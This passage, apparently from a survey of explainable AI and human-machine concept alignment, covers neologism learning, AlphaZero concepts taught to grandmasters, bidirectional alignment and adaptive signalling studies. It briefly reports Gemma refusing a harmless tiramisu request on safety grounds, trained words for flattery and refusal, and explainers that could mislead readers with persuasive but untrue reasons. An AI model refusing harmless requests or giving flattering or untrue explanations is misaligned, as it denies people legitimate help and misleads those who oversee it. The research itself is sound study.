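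A contrastive answer is therefore shorter, and the explainer can give it without knowing every cause. It also helps with teaching because, as Miller notes, the foil a person supplies shows which part of the model they don't understand. In a learning loop, the foil may also be the answer they think is correct. But people often just ask "why?", and the system has to guess what they expected. Falling back on "why a beetle and not anything else?" doesn't work, because answering that requires the full list of causes again.

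EluciDebug didn't have to guess which alternative the person had in mind because it had only two folders. It sized each word by how much more likely the word was in one folder than in the other, which amounts to answering "why hockey and not baseball?" The word "player" was about equally common in both, so it was not a reason to choose either. With a third folder for medicine, "player" would be a good reason to choose hockey over medicine but not over baseball, and a single display could not show both comparisons.

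Miller's survey also found that people rarely want every cause and are content with one or two that bear on their question. *Selective Explanations* (2023) takes up this point by using people's input to decide which parts of a model's explanation to show. The survey also found that people find a cause more satisfying than a probability, so telling someone that a message is 57 per cent likely to be personal does little to explain why it went where it did.

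Miller argues that complete explanations are too much for people to take in, which is in tension with the principle of completeness. Kulesza and colleagues report an earlier study in which people formed the best mental models when they had the most complete explanations. The two claims partly concern different tasks. A person who wants to know why one message is in the wrong folder needs a cause or two, but someone about to change the sorter's rules also needs to know what else the change will affect. EluciDebug met both needs by explaining the selected message in one panel and listing all the words in another.

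Miller allows that a convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause when the aim is to gain someone's trust. In a learning loop, such an explanation would be self-defeating, because the person would waste effort correcting a reason the model never used.

People also ask different kinds of questions. *GFGE* (2026) lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change and a global pattern. A rejected loan applicant might ask why the bank refused them, why it approved their neighbour, what would have happened if their salary had been higher, what they could do to qualify, or whom the bank usually refuses. A list of feature scores answers only the first question at best.

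*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, goes further and argues that something counts as an explanation only in relation to the question it answers. A developer and a regulator can both read the same feature attribution carefully and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual tests of an explanation, such as faithfulness and stability, assess how it relates to the model, not whether it answers the reader's question. The paper proposes keeping one record of each decision, using it to give a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions, and leaving any disagreement between the answers visible.

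Using people's terms isn't enough, because people who understand the same term may want to know different things about it. A loan officer and an applicant both understand "salary", but the officer may want to know whether the model gives it too much weight in general, while the applicant may want to know whether earning another 5,000 a year would have changed the decision.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a two-step method for explaining the decisions of a system that identifies fake reviews. The designers first choose what to explain, using concepts that match the users' own, and a language model then adapts the wording to the audience and context. The designers acknowledge that an explanation people find useful may not match the system's actual grounds for a decision.

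### Who supplies the terms?

The main objection to this view is that somebody has to provide the human concepts. EluciDebug didn't need this step because its inputs were already words. A robot's inputs are camera images and joint angles, so someone has to teach it what "close to the laptop" means. After reviewing more than a hundred papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that better-structured representations align better with people but always require more human effort. Concept bottleneck models, which compute every answer from a list of named concepts, also depend on this kind of work.

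Teaching a machine a person's terms can take a lot of effort. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, consider asking people to rate a feature in many different situations, for example by scoring how close a mug is to a laptop from 0 to 1. People have to give a burdensome number of ratings, and their ratings are imprecise.

They recommend asking for something easier, such as a *feature trace*. The person starts the robot's arm where the feature is strongest, with the mug right beside the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is weakest. Since closeness should fall steadily along the path, every earlier position should score higher than every later one. One movement with 20 recorded positions therefore yields 190 comparisons, and the person never has to give a number.

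Designers can sometimes use an existing set of terms. Bobu and Peng describe a system for teaching a robot to express emotions through movement. The system places every emotion on three scales from psychology: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal and dominance. Feedback about "happy" and "sad" therefore also helps the robot express emotions that lie between them.

The effort of teaching features also looks smaller over a robot's lifetime. A person who teaches the robot about laptops while it carries coffee doesn't have to repeat the lesson when it clears the table, whereas a demonstration of carrying coffee teaches mainly that task. But a representation that serves many tasks will contain features that are irrelevant to a given task, and these can become confounds. Bobu and Peng suggest letting the person indicate which features matter for the task at hand, which is much less work than teaching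 them.

Omissions are harder to deal with, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might care about. Bobu and Peng have the robot detect when something is missing. It assumes that people usually act in ways that serve their goals, and estimates how well any goal it can represent would explain what the person just did. If the robot can represent only tilt, and a person pushes it firmly without changing the tilt, no goal it can represent explains the push well. It can then ignore the push, learn from it cautiously, or stop and ask the person to teach it a new feature.

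This works only when the robot clearly can't explain the push. An inexperienced user may push clumsily, and from a few pushes the robot can't easily tell clumsiness from a missing feature. A robot with many features can usually find some combination that fits, even if it is the wrong one. If the mug becomes more level as the person moves it away from the laptop, tilt explains the push well enough, so the robot won't ask. Bobu and Peng expect more varied input to expose the mistake eventually, since no wrong goal can explain everything the person does. Defenders of labels hope to rule out the watermark rule in the same way.

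Even a person with unlimited patience can only teach concepts they have. If AlphaGo's 37th move was based on a pattern that no human player had thought of, no existing Go term would have described it.

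## The view that people should learn the machine's concepts

People who work with capable machines could learn concepts that the machines have and they lack. For example, Go players could study the pattern behind AlphaGo's 37th move and coin a term for it. Hewitt and colleagues argue for this approach in their position paper, and they doubt that machines will come to share human concepts automatically. They want researchers to create *neologisms*, new words for concepts that only people or only machines have so far.

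### Two overlapping sets of concepts

The argument rests on a picture that Been Kim, a co-author of the paper, had used in a 2022 conference talk. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim described one space of things people can represent and another of things machines can represent. The two overlap only partly, and move 37 lies in the part that only machines can represent. Kim thought that a shared language would probably not resemble any human language, and that tasks as different as construction and writing would need separate languages.

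Studies of chess programs have found both overlap and difference between human and machine concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be estimated accurately from the values inside its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy drops to 50–65 per cent.

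Hewitt and colleagues expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection, and they think familiar words hide the difference. Their example is a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", which may lead people to assume that it responds to whatever they would call sentiment. A new label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the match is partial. The same mistake could make a correction harmful. If a loan model's category "professional" means something like "has a steady salary", an officer who labels a freelance architect a professional will make a category that was working well less precise.

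A useful word also needs the right amount of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" applies to almost everything and conveys very little. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is too vague to help anyone predict or control its play. Chess players talk to each other using terms between these extremes, such as "fork" and "pin".

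Hewitt and colleagues want some words for teaching machines human concepts, such as what a user means by a varied set of answers, and others for teaching people machine concepts. Both people and machines would therefore have to learn, whereas the roboticists' view doesn't require people to.

### Teaching a model a new word

*Neologism learning* is their method for adding such words to a language model. A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The method has four steps:

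1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, and start its embedding as a copy of some neutral word's.
2. Collect questions and add a request that uses the token, such as "Give me a ~short answer." Pair each question with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't, usually the model's ordinary answer.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the first kind of response becomes more probable. All the model's other numbers stay fixed.
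4. Ask the model what the new word means.

The third step resembles the fitting of a reward model. Let g₁ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, and g₂ the same for the rejected one. The penalty is

−ln σ(β(g₁ − g₂)) − ln σ(βg₁), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and β sets how sharply the penalty responds. The first term shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens. Without the second, training could widen the gap just by making the rejected response less likely. With β at 0.2, lowering the rejected response by 10 gives a penalty of 0.82, while raising the chosen one by 10 gives 0.25.

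Since only the embedding changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent from the prompt.

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues used the method to learn how Gemma, a Google language model, grades answers. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word, "good-M", on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for "extremely good-M" answers, the scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" answers. When they asked for an "extremely not good-M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The new word had revealed a pattern in Gemma's grading, since the answers it scored lowest were often refusals.

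Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple concepts, with 2,100 examples for each, and tried them on 100 new questions. They measured how far each word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for "single-sentence answer" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, which works out at about two sentences per answer.

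They then replaced each new word with the model's own account of its meaning to see whether the account had the same effect, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*. The longer accounts came from a twelve-item questionnaire, which a stronger model condensed into one instruction. Scores above 100 per cent mean the model went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
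|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

### Would ordinary words do?

One objection is that people already have all the words they need. They often learn new things by combining familiar terms into a longer description, and a concept that nobody can describe in existing language may be impossible for people to understand. If so, researchers should look for better ways to translate machine concepts into plain English.

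Hewitt and colleagues concede in the position paper that a description may exist for any concept, but say that it could be long and cumbersome. Conversation would be slow for someone who had to describe a house whenever they mentioned one. Having a word for a concept also lets people combine it with other words, as in "houseboat" or "courthouse". Similarly, a user who knows what good-M means can ask for good-M answers "but make them short".

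The later results give the objection some support. For five of the seven concepts, long descriptions in ordinary English did about as well as the new word, or better. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions more directly on another model, Mistral 7B. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers that suit young schoolchildren. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and plain instructions closed 94.8 per cent. For answers that suit young schoolchildren, plain instructions did better, closing 85.7 per cent against 69.2 per cent for the new word.

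The words also combined less reliably than "house" and "boat" do in "houseboat". When Park and colleagues used both words in one request, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4 per cent. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues combined words more successfully, particularly when they trained each word in several kinds of sentence.

Neither experiment is a fair test of the need for new words, because people already had the concepts. The researchers had produced the training examples by asking a language model, in English, for short or flattering answers, so English could presumably already express the concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closer to an alien concept with a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, rates as more probable than a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples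 instead. A word can therefore carry such a concept from one machine to another, but this result doesn't show that a person who uses the word learns what those answers have in common.

### Synonyms that only machines share

The model's descriptions of its new words are sometimes easy to follow. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it was trained only on examples of such answers, without a definition.

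Other descriptions work on models but make no sense to people. In an informal trial, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had never been trained on the new word. They call such words *machine-only synonyms* because the words have similar effects on models but people see no apparent connection between them.

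Some of the odd synonyms may come from where training started. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for answers full of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". These last synonyms barely affected the model's answers, so they seem to be left over from the starting word. But an inherited synonym can still work, since "precise" shortened answers and closed 48 per cent of the gap.

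Machine-only synonyms are awkward for anyone who hopes to learn a machine's concepts by asking for definitions. A definition can pass the plug-in test by changing the model's behaviour as the new word does, yet still mislead its reader. Someone told that a model aims for "lack" would probably expect its answers to leave out something important. In the opposite case, Gemma could use "like" far more often on request but couldn't give a description that had the same effect.

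Later work improves the definitions without testing whether people understand them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to get more reliable accounts of trained embeddings by building each account a sentence at a time and keeping the best of several candidates. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test of understanding, which is whether a person can predict where the machine will apply the concept in new examples.

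A new word can be useful even if people never learn it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), researchers train a word to stand for a trait they are concerned about, use it as the model's only standing instruction during further training, and remove it before release.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts. The researchers looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them without words to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

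AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations, and its network produces thousands of internal values for every position it considers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those values. To find one, they looked for weights, most of them zero, that gave AlphaZero's preferred line of play a higher weighted total at every step than inferior lines it had also explored.

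Suppose the network had only two internal values. They are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 5) along an inferior line. Weights of (1, 0) fit because they give the preferred line a higher total at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. Weights of (0, 1) don't fit because they give the preferred line a lower total at the second step, 2 against 5. The researchers reversed the comparison for plans that work by avoiding something.

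They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve concepts the program had learned late. Most of the candidate concepts were still useless or already familiar, and two filters removed them.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. As the student, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. If the concept was useful, the student should improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

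The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from an equal number of patterns in human games. They kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's patterns consistently matched more closely. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles for each concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

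| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

The improvement is encouraging, but the study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between, so practice could explain part of the gain. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since there were only a dozen of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think experts who already search for such moves are less prone to this. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

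It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it directly. The pawn move weakens the black king enough to justify sacrificing the queen later. Another puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element isn't obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, which suggests that people can learn to act on a concept they can't name. But a player who can't name the concept would struggle to tell the machine when it had misapplied it, and a learning loop depends on that kind of correction.

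### A simpler strategy with a control group

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran the controlled comparison that the chess study lacks. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, where each link added or subtracted from their score. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so few were likely to find this strategy, but a learning program that practised on 1,000 networks found it within five minutes.

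The researchers created 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. Everyone in later generations saw the scores of several players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying the same networks alone. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

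Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and it spread from that person to four others. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of them it survived to the last generation, whose members had never watched a machine play. When participants in the mixed populations wrote down their approach, about 30 to 50 per cent of each generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses.

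The experiment shows that people can learn and pass on a machine's strategy that they would almost never have found themselves. But "accept losses early" is ordinary English, so the experiment also supports the claim that existing words are enough. Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will last among people if they would rarely make it themselves, can easily learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fails the second condition so far, because its success hasn't given biologists new intuitions.

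Professional Go may meet all three. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 10*, summarise a study by Shin and colleagues of 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after AlphaGo's victory, and new moves, previously no better than traditional ones, became associated with better play. Since the study only observed games, it can't show which concepts the players learned or that AlphaGo caused the improvement.

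### When learning repays the effort

The people in these studies needed very different amounts of skill and effort to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants needed a few minutes and no special skill. The chess players ranked in the top 0.004 per cent worldwide, and each worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles to learn three or four concepts. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn these concepts. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point in the position paper, using the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners benefit most from help with things just beyond what they can do alone. AlphaZero's concepts are probably well beyond that point for most chess players.

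Good explanations might make the machine's concepts easier to learn. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an "ultra-strong" learning system as one that can explain what it has learned well enough for people to do better than they would by studying alone. This standard is demanding because people often learn well by studying alone.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, applied it to fault-finding in electrical circuits. They wanted to teach people to choose the test that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven. Some participants studied only examples, some read short explanations by experts, and some read explanations that language models had written from a program's learned rules. All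 then worked on new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over studying alone, although AI judges had preferred explanations of this kind to the handwritten templates of earlier studies. The experts' short explanations helped only people who started with higher scores. These results are exploratory, and newer models may write better explanations. Still, the results fit a pattern that Ai and colleagues report from earlier experiments, in which an explanation did harm when it was harder to understand than the problem was to solve unaided.

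Research on human learning suggests some ways to make that effort more effective. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, note that people often ignore AI explanations and look for one mainly when they expect it to be useful. People learn more when an explanation builds on what they already know. Producing an explanation can also teach them more than receiving one, so a system could ask users to explain its action before showing them its own explanation. Schut and colleagues had the grandmasters summarise their thinking at every stage, which may itself have helped them learn. Simple explanations can leave people feeling that they understand when they don't.

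Imperfect explanations can still be useful. In an experiment Kim described in the 2022 talk, people played a cooking game with advice from a machine, some of it wrong. When the advice included a purpose, such as "chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce", flawed advice during training was as useful as perfect advice.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty recommend saving this kind of teaching for cases where the benefit is large. The benefit depends heavily on how often a person will use the concept. If a machine concept takes an hour to learn and saves 30 seconds per use, a person recovers the hour after 120 uses. An engineer who corrects the same model every day could reach that number within weeks, but someone who adjusts an email sorter twice a year would need 60 years. The calculation changes when a concept lets people do something they otherwise couldn't, as in Go, where one good idea can spread through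 a whole profession.

The concept also has to last long enough to be worth learning. An embedding trained for one model is meaningless in another with different internal values. What people learn about a machine transfers more easily, but it can go out of date when developers retrain the model, which Cursor does as often as every five hours. According to *Transferable XAI* (2026), people who move to a new system may carry over too little of what they learned from earlier explanations and have to start again, or carry over too much and misunderstand the new system.

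Some machine concepts aren't worth adopting. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty warn that explanations can hinder learning when they draw attention to misleading regularities, and a model may have picked up many of these from its data. The classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark had a concept that a person could learn in seconds. They could then predict the classifier's answers almost perfectly, but that knowledge would be best used to correct the classifier.

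## The view that both should adapt

Correcting the watermark classifier already requires both the person and the classifier to adapt somewhat, since the person has to learn the classifier's concept before they can change it. According to the last of the four views, this mutual adaptation should be normal in human-in-the-loop learning.

### Why neither set of terms should stay fixed

One argument for this view is that people's terms keep changing, as the gardening teacher's did during labelling, so a machine fitted to their original terms would gradually stop fitting. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that AI causes some of these changes. They cite a study in which an AI assistant changed how people wrote and how they saw their writing, which created new requirements for later assistants.

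People can also be wrong. Suppose a loan officer tells a model to stop treating frequent job changes as a risk, even though applicants who frequently change jobs default more often. If only the machine adapts, it has to adopt the mistake. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes this limitation in argument-based machine learning, where people attach reasons to their training examples. The machine has no way to refute a person's reason, and the person isn't expected to revise a hypothesis.

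Some early explanation systems were built on the opposite assumption, that the person had to do all the learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) contrasts this with research on how people explain things to each other, which describes them gradually adjusting as each takes the other's perspective. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) outlines a system that would work more like a conversation. After a first explanation, the user could ask for more detail about one group, such as women over 50, add features to the explanation's vocabulary or remove them, and correct the model.

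But the two sides can't revise their terms all the time. Once they have negotiated a meaning, they have to keep it long enough for corrections to take effect. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from the premise that a model and its user must use every concept in their vocabulary with the same meaning, because their messages are otherwise ambiguous. Suppose an officer counts freelance architects as professionals on Monday but not on Friday, and the model's category has also shifted by then. Nobody can tell whether Friday's correction concerns the applicant or the meaning of "professional".

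### Two directions of alignment

In AI research, *alignment* usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shen and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly treated it as a one-way process with a fixed target. They screened 34,213 publications, reviewed 411 of them published between January 2019 and January 2024, and sorted the work into two directions.

*Aligning AI to humans* covers how people express their values, through ratings, written principles or conversation, and how developers change the machine to incorporate those values. *Aligning humans to AI* covers how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI, and how they and society change their behaviour in response to it. People do most of the work in this second direction, and the machine supports their understanding.

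The definition of the second name includes criticism, although the name suggests that people should give way to machines. Someone who has learned that a classifier relies on watermarks has adapted to it in this sense, even if they then insist on changing it. The framework is less helpful on how far people should adapt. It also covers what AI systems produce but not their internal representations, so it doesn't address what should happen when a machine's concepts have no human counterpart.

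*Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) treats that mismatch as a problem of communication. On this account, a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person interpreting it and effectively communicated. In the toy loan models, an explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. "The score is 1.5p + 0.5q" could be perfectly faithful, but a loan officer has no concept of p. "The applicant is not a professional" is easy to understand, but unfaithful if the model never used that category. A correct list of 10,000 familiar words and their weights would communicate very little.

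Ayonrinde argues that *mechanistic interpretability*, which explains a network through the calculations inside it, has concentrated on faithfulness and paid too little attention to the person receiving the explanation. Ayonrinde proposes *concept enrichment*, which uses the AI's own representations to teach that person new concepts. It has two forms. Judging by the names, in *Pre-Explanation Learning* the person learns the necessary concepts before the explanation, and in *Mechanistic Socratic Explanation* they work them out through questions during it. Either way, the person has to study, and the explanation has to take account of what they already know.

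Even people who are willing to learn a machine's concepts might fail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, distinguishes machine concepts that people could learn with effort from *alien concepts*, which nobody could translate into human terms. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, teaching people would not make it understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. They offer no argument for the conjecture and call on others to formalise and prove it.

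They also doubt that anyone could explain a network purely in its own terms. For example, researchers train networks called *sparse autoencoders* to split another network's internal values into separate concepts, without specifying the concepts in advance. Yet anyone who uses one assumes that each concept is active only occasionally and that concepts combine by addition. Every method brings some human theory into the explanation, which is a reason to examine the person's assumptions as well as the machine's.

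### A language model as teacher

A language model can hold a conversation, so it could do some of this teaching itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a model should help people understand it, much as a tutor helps a student. They call this *agentic interpretability* and contrast it with *inspective* methods, in which researchers examine the internals of a passive model.

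Their definition has three parts. The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that the user didn't request. The conversation runs over many turns. The model also builds a mental model of the user, which it uses to help the user build a better mental model of it. Its mental model of the user can be as simple as a note that they said they don't know string theory, or as detailed as an organised map of everything they have understood or confused.

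In this view, the machine has the demanding job of working out what its user doesn't know. The person has to answer questions, show where they are confused and keep learning. Kim and colleagues value that learning for its own sake as well as for how it helps with the task, because they want people to keep up with increasingly capable models.

One of their hypothetical examples adds conversation to the grandmaster study. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then coin a name for an unfamiliar concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answer questions. In another example, a model trained on the full history of a software project, including failed experiments and the developers' discussions, points out patterns the developers have missed.

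Kim and colleagues present no experiment, and they acknowledge that a model often can't explain its own behavior, much as native speakers can't state the grammar they use. They hope conversation would help here too. A person could pose hypothetical cases, and both the person and the model could learn from the model's answers, so the person would be investigating with the model as well as learning from it.

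### When blue means left

Experiments on mutual adaptation have used much simpler signals than conversation. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) describes a person looking for a lost phone while carrying a device with coloured lights. The device has the phone's location but no agreed code for communicating it, and no information about what the person is trying to do.

Suppose the device learns to show blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, but the person reads the colours the other way round. The person then walks away from the phone every time. Once they see where the phone was, they can change how they read the colours, and the device can keep adjusting to their new behaviour.

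The device can get stuck on the wrong code because of its learning objective. LIMIT rewards signals that make the person's movements depend on the hidden information:

I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ)

Here θ is the phone's location, s is the person's position and a is their next move. H measures uncertainty, so I is the amount by which learning the phone's location reduces uncertainty about the person's move. If the phone is equally likely to be on either side, four kinds of walker would produce these values:

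| How the person moves | Uncertainty about the move | Uncertainty once the phone's side is known | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes towards the phone | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always goes away from the phone | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The last two walkers score equally well, so the device cannot use the objective to detect that its user is going the wrong way. Only the user can notice this, because only they know that they want the phone.

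LIMIT can't calculate this quantity directly for continuous movements, so it trains three small neural networks on an approximation. One chooses the signal, another predicts the person's move, and the third tries to recover the phone's location from the predicted moves. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = Σ ‖a − â‖² + Σ ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The first compares the person's actual move a with the predicted move â. The second compares the true location θ with the recovered location θ̂ and is large when different locations lead to the same moves. Training also draws on recent records far more often than old ones, so that a reading of blue that the person has abandoned does not keep influencing the device.

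Christie and Losey tested LIMIT on people in two studies. In one, conducted online, 37 participants guessed a phone's position from two coloured bars and then saw the answer. They guessed more accurately with LIMIT's signals than with signals from a random formula. However, the researchers had trained the signals in advance on synthetic data and kept them fixed, so only the people could adapt.

In the other study, where both sides could adapt, 11 people each did three tasks. They moved a robot arm in response to a musical note of varying pitch, walked to a hidden spot guided by two strips of lights, and adjusted a robot's path by feeling the pressure in air bags wrapped around the robot's arm. The comparison system also adjusted its signals, and it had the advantage of having access to the participants' goal. With the lights, people using LIMIT finished closer to the target but were not reliably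 faster. With the sounds and air bags, they were no more accurate but took shorter paths and less time. They also rated LIMIT's signals as more consistent and easier to understand, but did not reliably rate them as more intuitive.

These are encouraging results for a system that was never told the goal. But because the comparison system adapted too, the study can't show that mutual adaptation works better than having people learn a fixed code. A light is also much simpler than an explanation, since it only has to indicate where to go. Misunderstanding a concept such as Gemma's "lack" may go unnoticed for much longer than misreading a light, which soon leads people to the wrong place.

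### A test with simulated humans

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) compares two-way with one-way adaptation, but it uses computer programs in place of humans. Its method, BiCA (Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment), trains an AI and a simulated human together. The AI moves through an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and sees only the squares around it. The simulated human sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number of steps. It sometimes revises its code after a message from the AI, and random errors garble some of its messages.

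The pairs trained with BiCA reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of attempts, against 70.3 per cent for pairs in which only the AI adapted. They also needed slightly fewer steps, 53.8 against 59.7. Li and Song report much larger gains on measures they devised, such as the "mutual adaptation rate" (89.6 per cent against 27.2). That gap is weak evidence that mutual adaptation helps, since the researchers prevented one partner in the comparison pairs from adapting.

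The higher success rate is hard to interpret too. The one-way version also lacked BiCA's learned code, its component for translating between the two representations and its automatic instructor, any of which might have helped. When Li and Song tested 15 variants of BiCA, each succeeded in only 3 to 16 per cent of attempts. Some variants merely made a network larger, which shouldn't cut success from 85.5 per cent to around 9, and Li and Song don't explain the discrepancy. They also say that the learned codes beat handcrafted ones by 84 per cent and that two-way adaptation made the pairs 23 per cent more robust in unfamiliar conditions, but they give no table of results for either comparison.

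BiCA's idea of a budget for change is more useful. Training penalises either partner if its behaviour moves too far from where it started, which is meant to keep the simulated human from becoming whatever suits the AI. Designers can't apply this penalty directly to a real person. At most, they could monitor how much the person's judgments have shifted and limit the machine's messages when the shift becomes too large. Li and Song acknowledge that how much influence is acceptable isn't a purely technical question.

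### Measuring two moving targets

When both sides change, it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Kim and colleagues describe the person as "entangled" in the loop, because the person's replies help determine the explanation. Two users with the same background may take the conversation in different directions, and a small change in wording can produce a different answer from the model. This makes it hard to repeat experiments and design controlled comparisons.

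Kim and colleagues reply that researchers can measure the results. If the user wanted to improve the model, researchers can check whether its outputs are now closer to what the user meant. A method without explanations might achieve the same improvement, and Kim and colleagues accept that it would sometimes be the better choice. If the user wanted to learn from the model, researchers can test whether the user now predicts its behaviour better or performs better, for example by earning a higher chess rating.

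Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of people during development, because human studies are slow and expensive. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* goes further, proposing to train explainers with a reward for how well people perform after reading their answers, with a language model standing in for the person if necessary. However, an explainer trained on a substitute reader could learn to produce machine-only synonyms like "lack".

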